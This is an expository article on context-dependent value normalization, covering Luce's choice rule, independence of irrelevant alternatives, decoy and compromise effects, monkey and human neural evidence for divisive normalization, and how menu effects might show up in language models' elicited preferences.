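# Context-dependent value normalization and the coherence of learned AI preferences

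## Preferences, menus and what coherent choice requires

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now use these programs to make decisions as well as to write, and several research groups have begun to test whether the decisions reflect stable preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices like the following. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model must answer with a single letter. If we add portfolio C, with an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 25%, a chooser who likes return and dislikes risk has no reason to pick it, because it has a lower return and more risk than either of the others. But adding C might still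 change how the model chooses between A and B.

A model's preference between two options will stay the same when the rest of the list changes if it values each option independently, but may change if each value depends on the other options. Neuroscientists have found cells in animal brains that rescale their signal for an option's value by the values of other options, present or past. This rescaling is called value normalization. It is not yet known whether language models do something similar, or whether that would make their choices inconsistent. Landry and Webb (2019) note in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* that standard economic theories assume people value each option independently of the set it comes in, and that a large body of experiments contradicts this assumption.

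An option is anything the chooser can pick, and a menu is the set of options available in one choice. Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. The choice probability of A is the share of runs that produce A. A utility is a number assigned to each option so that the chooser picks options with higher numbers, or picks them more often. Menu dependence is a change in the preference between two options caused by the other options on the menu.

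### Luce's rule and the softmax

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the standard rule for choice with fixed values in 1959. Each option i has a positive value v_i, and the chooser picks it with probability

P(i) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all options j on the menu).

Suppose A has value 6 and B has value 3. When these are the only options, the chooser takes A with probability 0.67 and B with probability 0.33, odds of 2 to 1. Add C with value 1 and the probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A and B are each chosen less often, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1 because both values are divided by the same sum.

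Writing v_i as exp(u_i/τ) turns the rule into the softmax:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / (sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all j).

A language model picks its next token with this formula. The u_i are raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. Economists know the same formula as the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats the two names as interchangeable. Buchanan and Foster make the link to utility explicit. Sampling from a softmax gives the same probabilities as adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit and taking the largest, so the logits can serve as utilities. The log-odds between two options, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, is the gap between their logits divided by τ. Odds of 2 to 1 give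 log-odds of 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Language models keep the odds between options constant by construction only within a single prompt. Adding portfolio C makes the prompt longer, and the network computes every logit afresh from the new text. The architecture does not guarantee that the gap between the logits for A and B will stay the same.

### What an added option may and may not do

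Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between any two options to stay constant across menus. In the example above, a chooser whose probabilities go from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 satisfies IIA. A chooser whose probabilities go to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 violates it, because the odds between A and B fall from 2:1 to 5:3, a drop of 0.18 nats in log-odds.

IIA is arguably a condition of rationality. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that Luce's axiom is a probabilistic version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard consistency test for deterministic choices. Under the Weak Axiom, someone who chooses A when B is available should not choose B and reject A from another menu that offers both.

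Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. The shares 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 break IIA but respect regularity, because A and B have both lost share. Shares of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 break regularity, because B rises from 0.33 to 0.40 when an option that is almost never chosen is added. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that any violation of regularity also violates IIA. If the odds between the old options stay constant, as IIA requires, both must shrink in equal proportion to make room for the new one, so neither can grow.

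### Cycles and transitivity

Choices from menus of two can reveal a different problem, the preference cycle. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. No assignment of utilities can represent these preferences, because A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. A trader could also exploit them. If the chooser holds B, the trader could charge a small fee to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, leaving the chooser with B again and less money. Buchanan and Foster give this "money pump" as the reason cycles matter when a person delegates financial decisions to a model.

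Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cycles by requiring p(A,C) to be at least 0.5 whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 0.5. Tversky (1969) used this condition in *Intransitivity of Preferences* to look for cycles in human choice. In the same cases, strong stochastic transitivity also requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

Choices can satisfy the weak condition but fall well short of the strong one. For example, if p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.9 and p(A,C) = 0.7, strong transitivity fails because 0.7 is less than 0.9. There is still no cycle, and the utilities 3, 2 and 1 put the options in the right order. But the strengths of preference don't fit Luce's rule. Under that rule odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 9 to 1 for both A over B and B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.988. The actual odds are 7 to 3, so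 no fixed set of Luce values can produce these choices, even though the chooser has a ranking. Buchanan and Foster describe a similar pattern in language models, whose ordering of portfolios was fairly stable while the intensity of their preferences changed with the presentation.

People often fail strong transitivity as well. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, discuss a large class of human results that satisfy only an intermediate condition, moderate transitivity, which in its usual form requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 would pass that test and fail the strong one. (The example in the previous paragraph fails both.)

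*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that a failure of weak transitivity does not prove that anyone's preferences are intransitive, because the choices may come from a mixture of consistent rankings. A chooser might rank three options A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Every ranking is transitive, yet p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all two thirds. A language model whose ranking shifted with the wording of the prompt could produce the same figures if a researcher averaged its choices over wordings.

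From here on, "independence from irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) means the constant-odds condition, which Buchanan and Foster test. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) uses the term for a principle that is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity and has no logical connection with regularity. That principle must be a different one, because constant odds implies regularity.

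### Three ways a third option shifts choice

Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented three regular patterns of menu dependence in people. Two beers from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) can illustrate all three. The cheap beer costs $1.80 a six-pack and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the good beer costs $2.60 and is rated 70. The table lists three beers that might be added to the menu, each on the cheap beer's side of the range. The added $1.80 beer comes from the original experiment, and the other two are illustrations.

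| Added beer | Relation to the cheap beer | Effect | Who gains, relative to the other | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Same price, worse quality | Attraction | Cheap beer | IIA and regularity |
| $1.00, quality 30 | Makes it the middle option | Compromise | Cheap beer | IIA, sometimes regularity |
| $1.85, quality 51 | Nearly a copy | Similarity | Good beer | IIA |

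The attraction effect depends on what Huber and colleagues call asymmetric dominance. The cheap beer beats the newcomer outright, but the good beer does not, because it costs more than the newcomer. The newcomer is a decoy, an added option that few people choose but that shifts choice between the others. Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students such choices in six product categories. The option that dominated the decoy gained 9.2 percentage points on average, and its share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

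Part of their proposed explanation anticipates the idea of normalization. Without the decoy, quality on the menu runs from 50 to 70, and the good beer's lead of 20 points spans the whole range. With the decoy, quality runs from 40 to 70, and the same lead spans only two thirds of the range, which may make the lead look smaller. Huber and colleagues concluded that stretching the range could not fully explain the effect, because a decoy with a quality of 30 should then have worked better still, but moderate and extreme decoys of this type both added about 13 points.

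In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme rather than inferior, and it makes one of the original options the middle choice. In a study of 372 students, Simonson (1989, *Choice Based on Reasons*) found that products' shares were on average 17.5 points higher when they were the middle option. The effect always violates IIA but only sometimes violates regularity, because the added option also takes share from the middle option and may leave it with less than before. Simonson prevented this in one category, calculator batteries, by listing the added model as out of stock. A battery with a 12-hour life took 66% of choices when the unavailable model made it the middle option and 40% when it did not.

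The similarity effect, which Huber and colleagues trace to work by Amos Tversky in 1972, goes in the opposite direction. A new option takes most of its share from the existing option it most resembles. If a cheap beer and a good beer split the market evenly and a near-copy of the cheap one arrives, each cheap beer might end up with 25% and the good one with 50%. The odds of choosing the good beer over the original cheap one were even and are now 2 to 1, though no one has chosen unreasonably. This is the standard reason for doubting that every violation of IIA is a fault.

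Each of these effects compares a menu of two options with a menu of three, whereas a preference cycle appears among pairs alone, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Rath and colleagues review several failures to reproduce the well-known attraction effect, including a careful study with films that found no effect. They argue from their own experiments that it appears only when the decoy is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio does not meet this condition because both of the original portfolios dominate it, so their design tests IIA but provides little evidence about the attraction effect.

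### Measuring preferences in a language model

The usual way to elicit preferences from a language model is to make it choose between two things, many times over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, showed models two at a time, and required the answer "A" or "B". They generally sampled each prompt ten times and ran every pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and

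P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted means predict choices on pairs held back from the fitting, the preferences are close to a single ranking. A good fit is weaker evidence than it may appear. The formula guarantees weak transitivity, but because the variances differ between outcomes it allows failures of strong transitivity. And since every menu in the experiment has two options, the method cannot detect what a third would do.

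Asking each question in both orders matters because models often favour a label. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first; at $10,000 it consistently took the money, and at $1,000 the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the constant "A" as indifference, and found that averaging the two orders, which turns it into a 50–50 split, made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate. A bias towards one position, added to a real preference, would probably produce the same pattern, so this evidence does not show which explanation is right. The correction is similar in either case. Buchanan and Foster take the log-odds of choosing the first-listed option in each order and halve the difference. If the log-odds for the first-listed portfolio are 1.5 nats in one order and −0.5 in the other, the corrected preference is 1.0 nat and the position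 bias is 0.5.

A model produces its choices by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Researchers can train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict a quantity such as an outcome's fitted utility from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that such probes predicted preferences better in larger models, approaching the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to choices. However, they gave the network one outcome at a time, so their probes could not show whether an outcome's value changes with the other options offered. A probe can also succeed even if the model does not use the information it extracts. Researchers usually test for this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction, often the one a probe has found, to the activations while the model is working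 and seeing whether its choices change. If they do, there is a case for calling the internal state a value representation, meaning one that tracks how favourable an option is to the chooser and helps determine the choice.

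## How brains scale value to the options at hand

The formula that neuroscientists now use for value comes from research on vision. A cell in the visual cortex responds to what appears in one small patch of the scene. A pattern outside that patch will not make the cell fire, but it can weaken the cell's response to a pattern inside. Models of this effect divide the cell's own input by the summed input to a large population of similar cells, a computation known as divisive normalization. Louie and Glimcher (2012), in *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*, review evidence that some neurons treat value in the same way. For option i on a menu, the formula is

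R_i = K v_i / (s + sum of w_j v_j over all options j on the menu).

R_i is the firing rate of the neurons that represent option i, and v_i is that option's value by itself. K sets the highest rate the neurons can reach. The sum includes option i, and each weight w_j sets how strongly option j adds to the divisor. If every weight is zero, there is no normalization. The constant s controls how quickly the rate levels off. With a weight of 1, an option on its own drives the neurons to half their maximum rate when its value equals s. If s is much larger than the values on offer, the divisor hardly changes from one menu to the next.

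Suppose K is 100 spikes per second, s is 10 and every weight is 1. An option worth 60 produces 86 spikes per second on its own, 50 beside an option worth 50, and 40 when a third option worth 30 is added. Adding the third option also lowers the rate for the option worth 50 from 42 to 33. The better option still has the higher rate, by the same ratio of 6 to 5, but the gap narrows from 8.3 spikes per second to 6.7.

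The psychologist Richard Herrnstein had earlier found that pigeons divided their responses between two options in proportion to the rewards each one delivered. This suggests that the brain might represent the fraction v_1/(v_1 + v_2), which is a special case of the formula with s at zero and both weights equal to 1.

### Recordings from parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of a monkey's brain, helps control where the animal looks. Each neuron there responds to targets in one region of the visual field, called its response field, and fires more when a target in that region signals a larger reward. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, asked whether the firing also depends on the rewards for targets elsewhere. They recorded 89 neurons in two monkeys, with water as the reward.

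In one task, the target inside the response field was always worth 260 microlitres of water, and a second target outside it was worth between 130 and 260. The neurons fired less as the outside target became more valuable. In another task, the monkeys saw one, two or three targets, worth 65, 130 and 260 microlitres, in all seven possible combinations. The target worth 130 always appeared inside the response field and the others outside it. Larger rewards outside again reduced the firing, even when the response field was empty.

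The result for empty response fields counts against Herrnstein's fraction, because the fraction is zero for an empty field however good the other targets are. The researchers therefore added a baseline term to the numerator, so that the predicted rate for an empty field falls as the divisor grows. This version fitted better than both the fraction and a model in which firing follows the difference between the values inside and outside the field. *Dynamic Divisive Normalization Predicts Time-Varying Value Coding in Decision-Related Circuits* (Louie, LoFaro and colleagues, 2014) later reported that this version accounts for 96% of the variance in the neurons' average activity across reward conditions.

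In both tasks, the monkeys held their gaze still for a second and then looked at the target they were told to, rather than choosing one. This kept signals about the animal's own decision out of the recordings. The results therefore show how these neurons represent value, but not whether the rescaling changes any decision. Attention also complicates the interpretation, because a valuable target may well attract it, and Louie and Glimcher acknowledge that neurons in this area also respond to visual salience and to where the animal is attending. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Rorie, Gao and colleagues, 2010) reports the same basic finding from another laboratory. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots for different rewards, and neurons in the same area fired more for a given reward when the other target offered a small one.

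A small circuit could carry out the division. In the 2014 model each option has an excitatory neuron, which carries the output, and an inhibitory partner, which adds up the outputs of all the excitatory neurons and divides its partner's input. In the simplest version the circuit settles where

R_i = v_i / (1 + sum of all the R_j).

When an option worth 30 is presented alone, the output for it settles at 5, because 30/(1 + 5) = 5. If we add an option worth 12, the outputs settle at about 4.3 and 1.7, which sum to 6 and make the divisor 7. This circuit divides by the neurons' outputs instead of by the raw values, but it fits the parietal data almost exactly as well as the original formula, with one fewer parameter. It also predicts that suppression by other options arrives slightly later than the response to the option itself, because the excitatory neurons must fire before inhibition can build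 up. Louie and colleagues found this delay in their recordings.

### Free and forced choices

In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) looked for the same computation in a frontal region that many earlier studies had linked to value. Two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a gamble that gave water half the time, with pie charts showing the amounts. The researchers analysed 101 neurons in three periods of each trial: when the options appeared, when the monkey moved its eyes, and when the outcome arrived. In 81 of the 303 combinations of neuron and period (27%), firing rose with the expected value of one option and fell with that of the other.

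Within those 81 cases, the divisive formula with a baseline term fitted better than the simple fraction, the difference between the values, or range normalization, which scales a value by the lowest and highest values in its context. The divisive formula explained 40% of the variance in average responses. The researchers had selected these cases because they depended on both options in opposite ways. The result is therefore good evidence about the form of the relative signals in this region, but most of the region's activity did not meet that criterion.

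Each block of trials began with 36 forced choices, in which the computer decided which option the monkey had to take, followed by 50 free ones. The pie charts and the timing were the same in both. On forced trials the gamble's expected value had about 45% less influence on firing than on free trials, and the certain option's had about 36% less. The influence stayed flat throughout the forced trials and rose only once the free ones began, which is evidence against a slow adjustment to the new block as the explanation.

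Yamada and colleagues suggest that this region contributes value signals mainly when the animal has meaningful alternatives to compare. Normalization can't generally require such alternatives, since the parietal neurons normalized in tasks that offered no choice.

### From firing rates to choices

Dividing firing rates by a shared term does not necessarily change choices. If the probability of choosing each option were proportional to its firing rate, the divisor would cancel, and the odds in the earlier example would stay at 6 to 5 regardless of the other options. Normalization does affect choice if decisions depend on the gap between rates. Because neurons fire irregularly, the brain has to compare noisy signals, and noise overturns a gap of 6.7 spikes per second more easily than a gap of 8.3. If the rates enter a softmax, the log-odds between the two options shrink by a fifth, as the gap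 does, which violates IIA. The better option still has the higher rate, however, as long as all the options share one divisor.

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, tested the prediction in monkeys and people, and reported that it held in both. The human experiment began with 40 volunteers who had fasted for four hours. They stated the most they would pay, up to $4, for each of 30 snacks, under auction rules that made an honest bid the best strategy. They then made 250 choices from menus of three snacks, two from the volunteer's ten favourites and one from the other twenty.

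The researchers excluded the few trials in which a volunteer chose the third snack, to see how its presence affected choice between the other two. They grouped the remaining trials by how the bid for the third snack compared with the average bid for the top two, then measured how strongly choice between the top two depended on the difference in their bids. This dependence weakened as the third snack got better, as normalization predicts, but recovered somewhat when the third snack was nearly as good as the others.

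Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2021), in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, returned to these 10,000 choices to compare divisive normalization with rival models. They also ran a second experiment, in which 30 new volunteers chose from menus of two to twelve snacks. Their formula has a more flexible divisor:

z_i = v_i / (σ + ω (sum of v_j^β)^(1/β)).

Here z_i is the rescaled value, σ corresponds to s, and ω sets the strength of normalization. When the exponent β is 1, the divisor contains a plain sum, as in the parietal formula. As β grows, the divisor comes to depend almost entirely on the value of the best option. The main alternatives were a probit model, which adds normally distributed noise to values that do not depend on the menu, and a model that divides each value by the menu's range. Under range scaling, raising the value of the worst of three snacks narrows the range and magnifies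 the gap between the other two, the opposite of what the normalization model predicts.

The table gives each model's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. All four models here assume independent noise.

| Model | Menus of three | Menus of two to twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Probit, no normalization | 16,316 | 20,142 |
| Range scaling | 16,089 | 19,847 |
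| Divisive, plain sum (β = 1) | 15,907 | 20,118 |
| Divisive, β free to vary | 15,790 | 19,475 |

Divisive normalization with a free exponent scores best in both experiments. When Webb and colleagues applied its parameters from the first experiment unchanged to the second, which had different participants, it scored 19,480, better than either rival fitted directly to the new data. This is good evidence that the amount of noise in people's choices depends systematically on the menu.

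The evidence for the plain sum, the form that fits the neurons, is much weaker. On the larger menus it fits barely better than the probit and clearly worse than range scaling. The best-fitting exponents, about 26 and 19, are so high that the divisor is close to the value of the best snack alone, and a mediocre third snack would hardly change it. Allowing the noise in different options to be correlated further improved the fit to the menus of three, to 15,654, and lowered the exponent to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. When an option's own value was given a separate weight in the divisor, that weight was estimated at about 3.5. The choice data therefore support some kind of divisive scaling but do not establish what goes into the divisor.

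### Scaling by past values

The brain also scales value according to the rewards it has recently encountered. Louie and Glimcher describe two experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex that at first appeared to conflict. Tremblay and Schultz showed monkeys cues for only two rewards in each block of trials. In 40 of 65 reward-sensitive neurons, the response to a reward depended on which other reward was in the block. A neuron might respond weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better, and strongly when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed three pairs of juices at random from trial to trial, and found that neurons responded the same way to an offer of one juice whichever juice it was paired with.

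The order of the trials can explain the difference. If neurons adjust to the rewards of the last several minutes, a block with only two rewards will change their scale, whereas a random mixture keeps the recent history much the same throughout. Padoa-Schioppa (2009) supported this explanation by reanalysing earlier recordings in which the range of juice amounts varied. In units of the preferred juice, the offers might run from 0 to 2 for one neuron's recording and from 0 to 10 for another's. Neurons responded with about the same top rate to the best offer in either range, so each extra unit of value raised firing less when the range was wide, an effect called range adaptation. In the simplest version, an offer worth 2 produces the maximum rate in the narrow range and a fifth of the possible increase in the wide one.

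This kind of adaptation could badly distort choices. Suppose the value of apple juice offers ranges from 0 to 2 and the value of grape juice offers from 0 to 10, in the same units, and separate neurons adapt to each juice. An apple offer worth 2 and a grape offer worth 10 would then produce the same firing rate, and a chooser who simply compared rates would be indifferent between them. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences between juices, although the neurons' responses had adapted. The paper concludes that a later stage of the decision circuit corrects for the rescaling. A researcher who finds a rescaled value signal therefore can't assume that choices will show the same distortion.

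Choices may become more or less consistent even if preferences do not change. In *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018), two monkeys made the same test choices between two juices when the surrounding rewards were either narrowly or widely spread. With the wide spread, their choices were on average less sensitive to differences in value, but the point at which they valued the two juices equally did not move. Results varied a good deal between sessions, and some showed the opposite effect.

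People's stated values appear to shift with the options they have recently seen. In *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process* (2017), Khaw, Glimcher and Louie had hungry volunteers bid for 30 snacks and then make 300 more bids on only their ten favourites or their ten least favourites. When the full set returned, people who had been bidding on poor snacks bid about 10% more than before, and those who had been bidding on good ones bid less. The change faded over several dozen trials. Someone who would pay 70 cents for a snack, and 77 cents an hour later only because the snacks in between were bad, is pricing inconsistently. Khaw and colleagues explain the shift with a model that divides each snack's value by a term that includes an average of recent values.

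### Why a brain might normalize

In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) argues that these inconsistencies result from using limited resources well, because precision takes energy. By his figures, a person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day and the brain uses 400 of them, so a brain with ten times the precision would need another 3,600 if its energy use rose in proportion. Choosing the second-best snack now and then is a smaller loss than having to find that much more food.

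Neurons also have a limited range of firing rates, and noise makes nearby rates hard to tell apart. A neuron can make the best use of its range if its firing rate changes steeply across the values it is likely to encounter and only slightly across the rest. In Glimcher's illustration, most rewards in the environment are worth about 15. If a neuron tuned to that environment fires at half its maximum rate, the reward must be between 13 and 17, whereas the same reading from a neuron whose rate rises in a straight line across all possible rewards could mean anything from 20 to 43. If the environment changes, the tuned neuron's responses will reflect the old environment until it adapts.

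Webb and colleagues make a related argument about the current menu. If the noise is constant and firing has a ceiling, multiplying every value by the largest factor that fits under the ceiling produces the fewest errors, because it spreads the options as far apart as possible. The best divisor is the plain sum of the options' values if the ceiling applies to total firing, and the best option's value if each option has its own ceiling.

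However, the proof compares only codes that keep values in proportion. A code that first subtracted the lowest value among the options could do better. With two options, it would always give firing rates of zero and the maximum, which is the widest gap possible. The proof therefore gives a good reason to rescale values, but it does not show that division is the best way to do so.

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2019), in *Choice-theoretic foundations of the divisive normalization model*, prove that three descriptions of a chooser are equivalent: the normalization model, a set of testable conditions on choice probabilities, and a trade-off between the expected value of what the chooser gets and an entropy-based penalty for making choices less random. Entropy measures how spread out the choice probabilities are. It is highest when every option is equally likely and zero when the chooser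 always takes the same one.

A short calculation shows how the trade-off leads to normalization. Suppose the chooser picks probabilities p_i to maximise

(sum of p_i v_i) + λH, where H = −(sum of p_i ln p_i) is the entropy.

The parameter λ sets how much value the chooser must gain to justify a given reduction in randomness. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives p_i proportional to exp(v_i/λ), which is the softmax with temperature λ. If λ is the same for every menu, IIA holds. If λ instead rises with the value of the menu, so that λ = (s + sum of w_j v_j)/K, the exponent v_i/λ equals R_i, the normalized firing rate.

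An entropy cost alone therefore cannot justify menu-dependent choice. The penalty for precision must also increase with the value of the options. A limited firing range would be one reason, because neurons would have to represent large values within the same range as small ones. The theorem does not establish this biological claim.

### The dispute over third options

An added option could make choices worse by drawing attention, without changing how the brain scales value. Gluth and colleagues (2018) argue in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* that valuable items attract attention even when they are irrelevant to the decision. Eye-tracking showed that volunteers looked longer at high-value items, and that the volunteers most distracted by these items made the worst decisions.

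Gluth and colleagues revisited a 2014 experiment in which Chau and colleagues had reported that a better third option made choices between the other two more accurate, the reverse of what divisive normalization predicts. They did not find that effect. In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* (2020), they also failed to reproduce the effect that Louie and colleagues had reported in the 2013 snack experiment. An online atlas of replications maintained by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists this as the only recorded replication of the 2013 study and classes it as failed. In a commentary published with the new results, Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020) called the data valuable but considered the question still open.

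Webb, Glimcher and Louie responded by reanalysing the new data. Glimcher, an author of both the original study and the reanalysis, reports in his 2022 review that most of the participants did show the effect, though somewhat more weakly than expected. But about half would lean in the predicted direction by chance if there were no effect, so a majority alone is weak evidence. The failed replication and the reanalysis are both consistent with a small real effect, but also with no effect and a very small majority that arose by chance.

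Chau and colleagues offered a different reconciliation in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020). They argue that a valuable third option has both a harmful effect, through normalization, and a helpful one, and that both appear in data from three research sites. These effects could cancel out when averaged over all trials, which would explain why some studies find no effect. They also suggest that earlier analyses may have been biased by treating two-option trials as if they had a third option worth zero.

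The journal's reviewers found that last point plausible but questioned the statistics. They asked why the main analysis left out the combined value of the two main options, which both the 2014 and 2018 analyses had included. The omission matters because normalization itself implies that accuracy falls as that combined value rises. An account that allows effects in both directions is also hard to test unless it specifies beforehand when each effect should appear.

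Glimcher concedes that third-option effects are more controversial than the other behaviour he attributes to normalization, such as the extra errors people make when choosing from many options. The neural evidence is also disputed. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's main valuation areas as scant, though it allows that parietal cortex may show it. It also finds that the divisive rule fits human reward learning poorly. The parietal recordings remain the best evidence for the formula. Researchers have not yet settled whether a better third option makes people worse at choosing between the other two, or by how much.

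## Which forms of normalization make choices inconsistent

Experiments have not settled how much normalization affects people's choices, but we can calculate what each version of it would do. Suppose choices follow a softmax with a slope (inverse temperature) of 20. The log-odds between two options are then 20 times the gap between their scores. A higher slope would mean less noise.

In the simplest case, a chooser learns a value for each option on a scale set by past rewards and uses it unchanged in every new menu. These values can be wrong, as in the apple and grape juice example, but they don't depend on the current menu, so softmax choices based on them satisfy IIA and regularity and can't form a cycle. A third option can change the relative preference between two others only if the scale depends on the current menu.

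### One value per option

In an example of divisive normalization, option A is worth 10, option B is worth 8, and K, s and every weight equal 1. With no other options, the scores are 10/19 and 8/19, a gap of 0.105. Adding an option C worth 2 raises the divisor to 21, and a C worth 7 raises it to 26.

| Third option | Log-odds of A over B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 89.1% | 10.9% | – |
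| C = 2 | 1.90 | 87.0% | 13.0% | under 0.1% |
| C = 7 | 1.54 | 76.1% | 16.3% | 7.6% |

The shared divisor keeps A ahead of B in every row. If A and B were worth the same, no third option could break the tie. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore cannot reproduce some effects that attribute-based models can.

The odds change, so IIA fails. Regularity also fails, because adding C raises B's share. The larger divisor brings the normalized values of A and B closer together, and B gains more share from A than it loses to C. This happens only when choices are fairly precise. With a slope of 5 instead of 20, adding a C worth 2 lowers B's share from 37% to 35%. Webb and colleagues prove that regularity fails when noise is low enough and holds when noise is high enough, and their simulations suggest that the failures cover a small range of cases. The best option never gains share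 this way, so when a decoy makes the better of two options more popular, the effect must have another cause.

Choices between two options stay orderly. If the options are worth x and y, the gap between their scores is

g(x,y) = (x − y) / (s + x + y).

The gap has a positive derivative with respect to x, (s + 2y)/(s + x + y)², and a negative derivative with respect to y, −(s + 2x)/(s + x + y)², so it widens when the better option improves or the worse one gets worse. If A is worth more than B and B more than C, then g(A,C) is larger than g(B,C), because A is better than B, and larger than g(A,B), because C is worse than B. The probability of choosing A over C is therefore higher than that of choosing A over B or B over C. This satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles.

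The strengths of preference still do not fit Luce's rule. With C worth 2, the log-odds are 2.11 for A over B and 10.91 for B over C. If each option had a fixed Luce value, the log-odds of A over C would be the sum of these, 13.02, but the divisive rule gives 12.31. The strength of a preference also depends on how large the values are overall. Options worth 110 and 108 differ by as much as A and B do, but the chooser would take the better one only 55% of the time.

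Behaviour alone can't show that values have shrunk. Webb and colleagues point out that multiplying through by the divisor gives an equivalent model in which the values stay fixed and the noise grows with the menu. The effect on choices also depends on the shape of the noise. With the Gumbel noise that underlies the softmax, the odds of A over B fall steadily as C improves. With independent normal noise, they fall at first, then rise once C is good enough to take a significant share of choices, because C's noisy value exceeds B's more often than it exceeds A's. That might explain why the volunteers in the 2013 snack experiment became somewhat more accurate again when the third snack was nearly as good as the others.

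### Range scaling, attribute by attribute

Most of the menu effects found in people involve options with several attributes, such as price and quality. A chooser could normalize each attribute separately and add up the results. Under range normalization, option x scores

(sum over attributes n of (x_n − lowest_n) / (highest_n − lowest_n)),

where the lowest and highest values are those on the current menu. When there are only two options, the better one on each attribute scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the rule just counts the attributes that each option wins.

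Counting the attributes on which each option wins can produce a cycle. Suppose three flats have these ratings for size, light and quiet: X = (1, 2, 3), Y = (2, 3, 1) and Z = (3, 1, 2). Y beats X on size and light, Z beats Y on size and quiet, and X beats Z on light and quiet, although each flat's ratings add up to 6. When all three flats are compared together, each scores 1.5, so the scores don't show the cycle. In a pairwise comparison, the size of a win makes no difference, so Y would still beat X if X's rating for quiet were 100 instead of 3.

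The same rule produces an attraction effect. The options A = (4, 2) and B = (2, 4) tie with a score of 1.00 each. If D = (4, 1) is added, which A dominates and B does not, the values on the second attribute run from 1 to 4, so A scores 1/3 there instead of 0. A's total rises to 1.33 and B's stays at 1.00. If the softmax slope is above about 2.1, A's share rises above 50%, which breaks regularity. D can also reverse a preference. If the second attribute counted for 1.1 times as much as the first, B would win by 0.10 without D and lose by 0.27 with it. With equal weights, D scores the same as B, which is implausible because few people choose a decoy of this kind.

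### Comparing options two at a time

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, apply division to each attribute instead. An option's value depends on a comparison with every other option on every attribute:

V(x) = (sum over attributes n and other options y of x_n / (x_n + y_n)).

The basic version has no free parameters. Landry and Webb cite eye-tracking studies in which people mostly compared options in pairs, one attribute at a time.

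The three flats form a cycle under this rule too. In the choice between X and Y, Y scores 2/3 + 3/5 + 1/4 = 1.517 and X scores 1/3 + 2/5 + 3/4 = 1.483. Y wins by 0.033, and Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same margin. At a slope of 20, each winner would be chosen 66% of the time.

The cycle arises because the rule compresses large differences. The contrast between two ratings is their difference divided by their sum, which is 0.333 for 2 against 1, 0.200 for 3 against 2, and 0.500 for 3 against 1. Y's two small advantages over X therefore add up to 0.533, slightly more than the 0.500 for X's one large advantage. If the rule added up the ratings instead, the flats would have equal totals.

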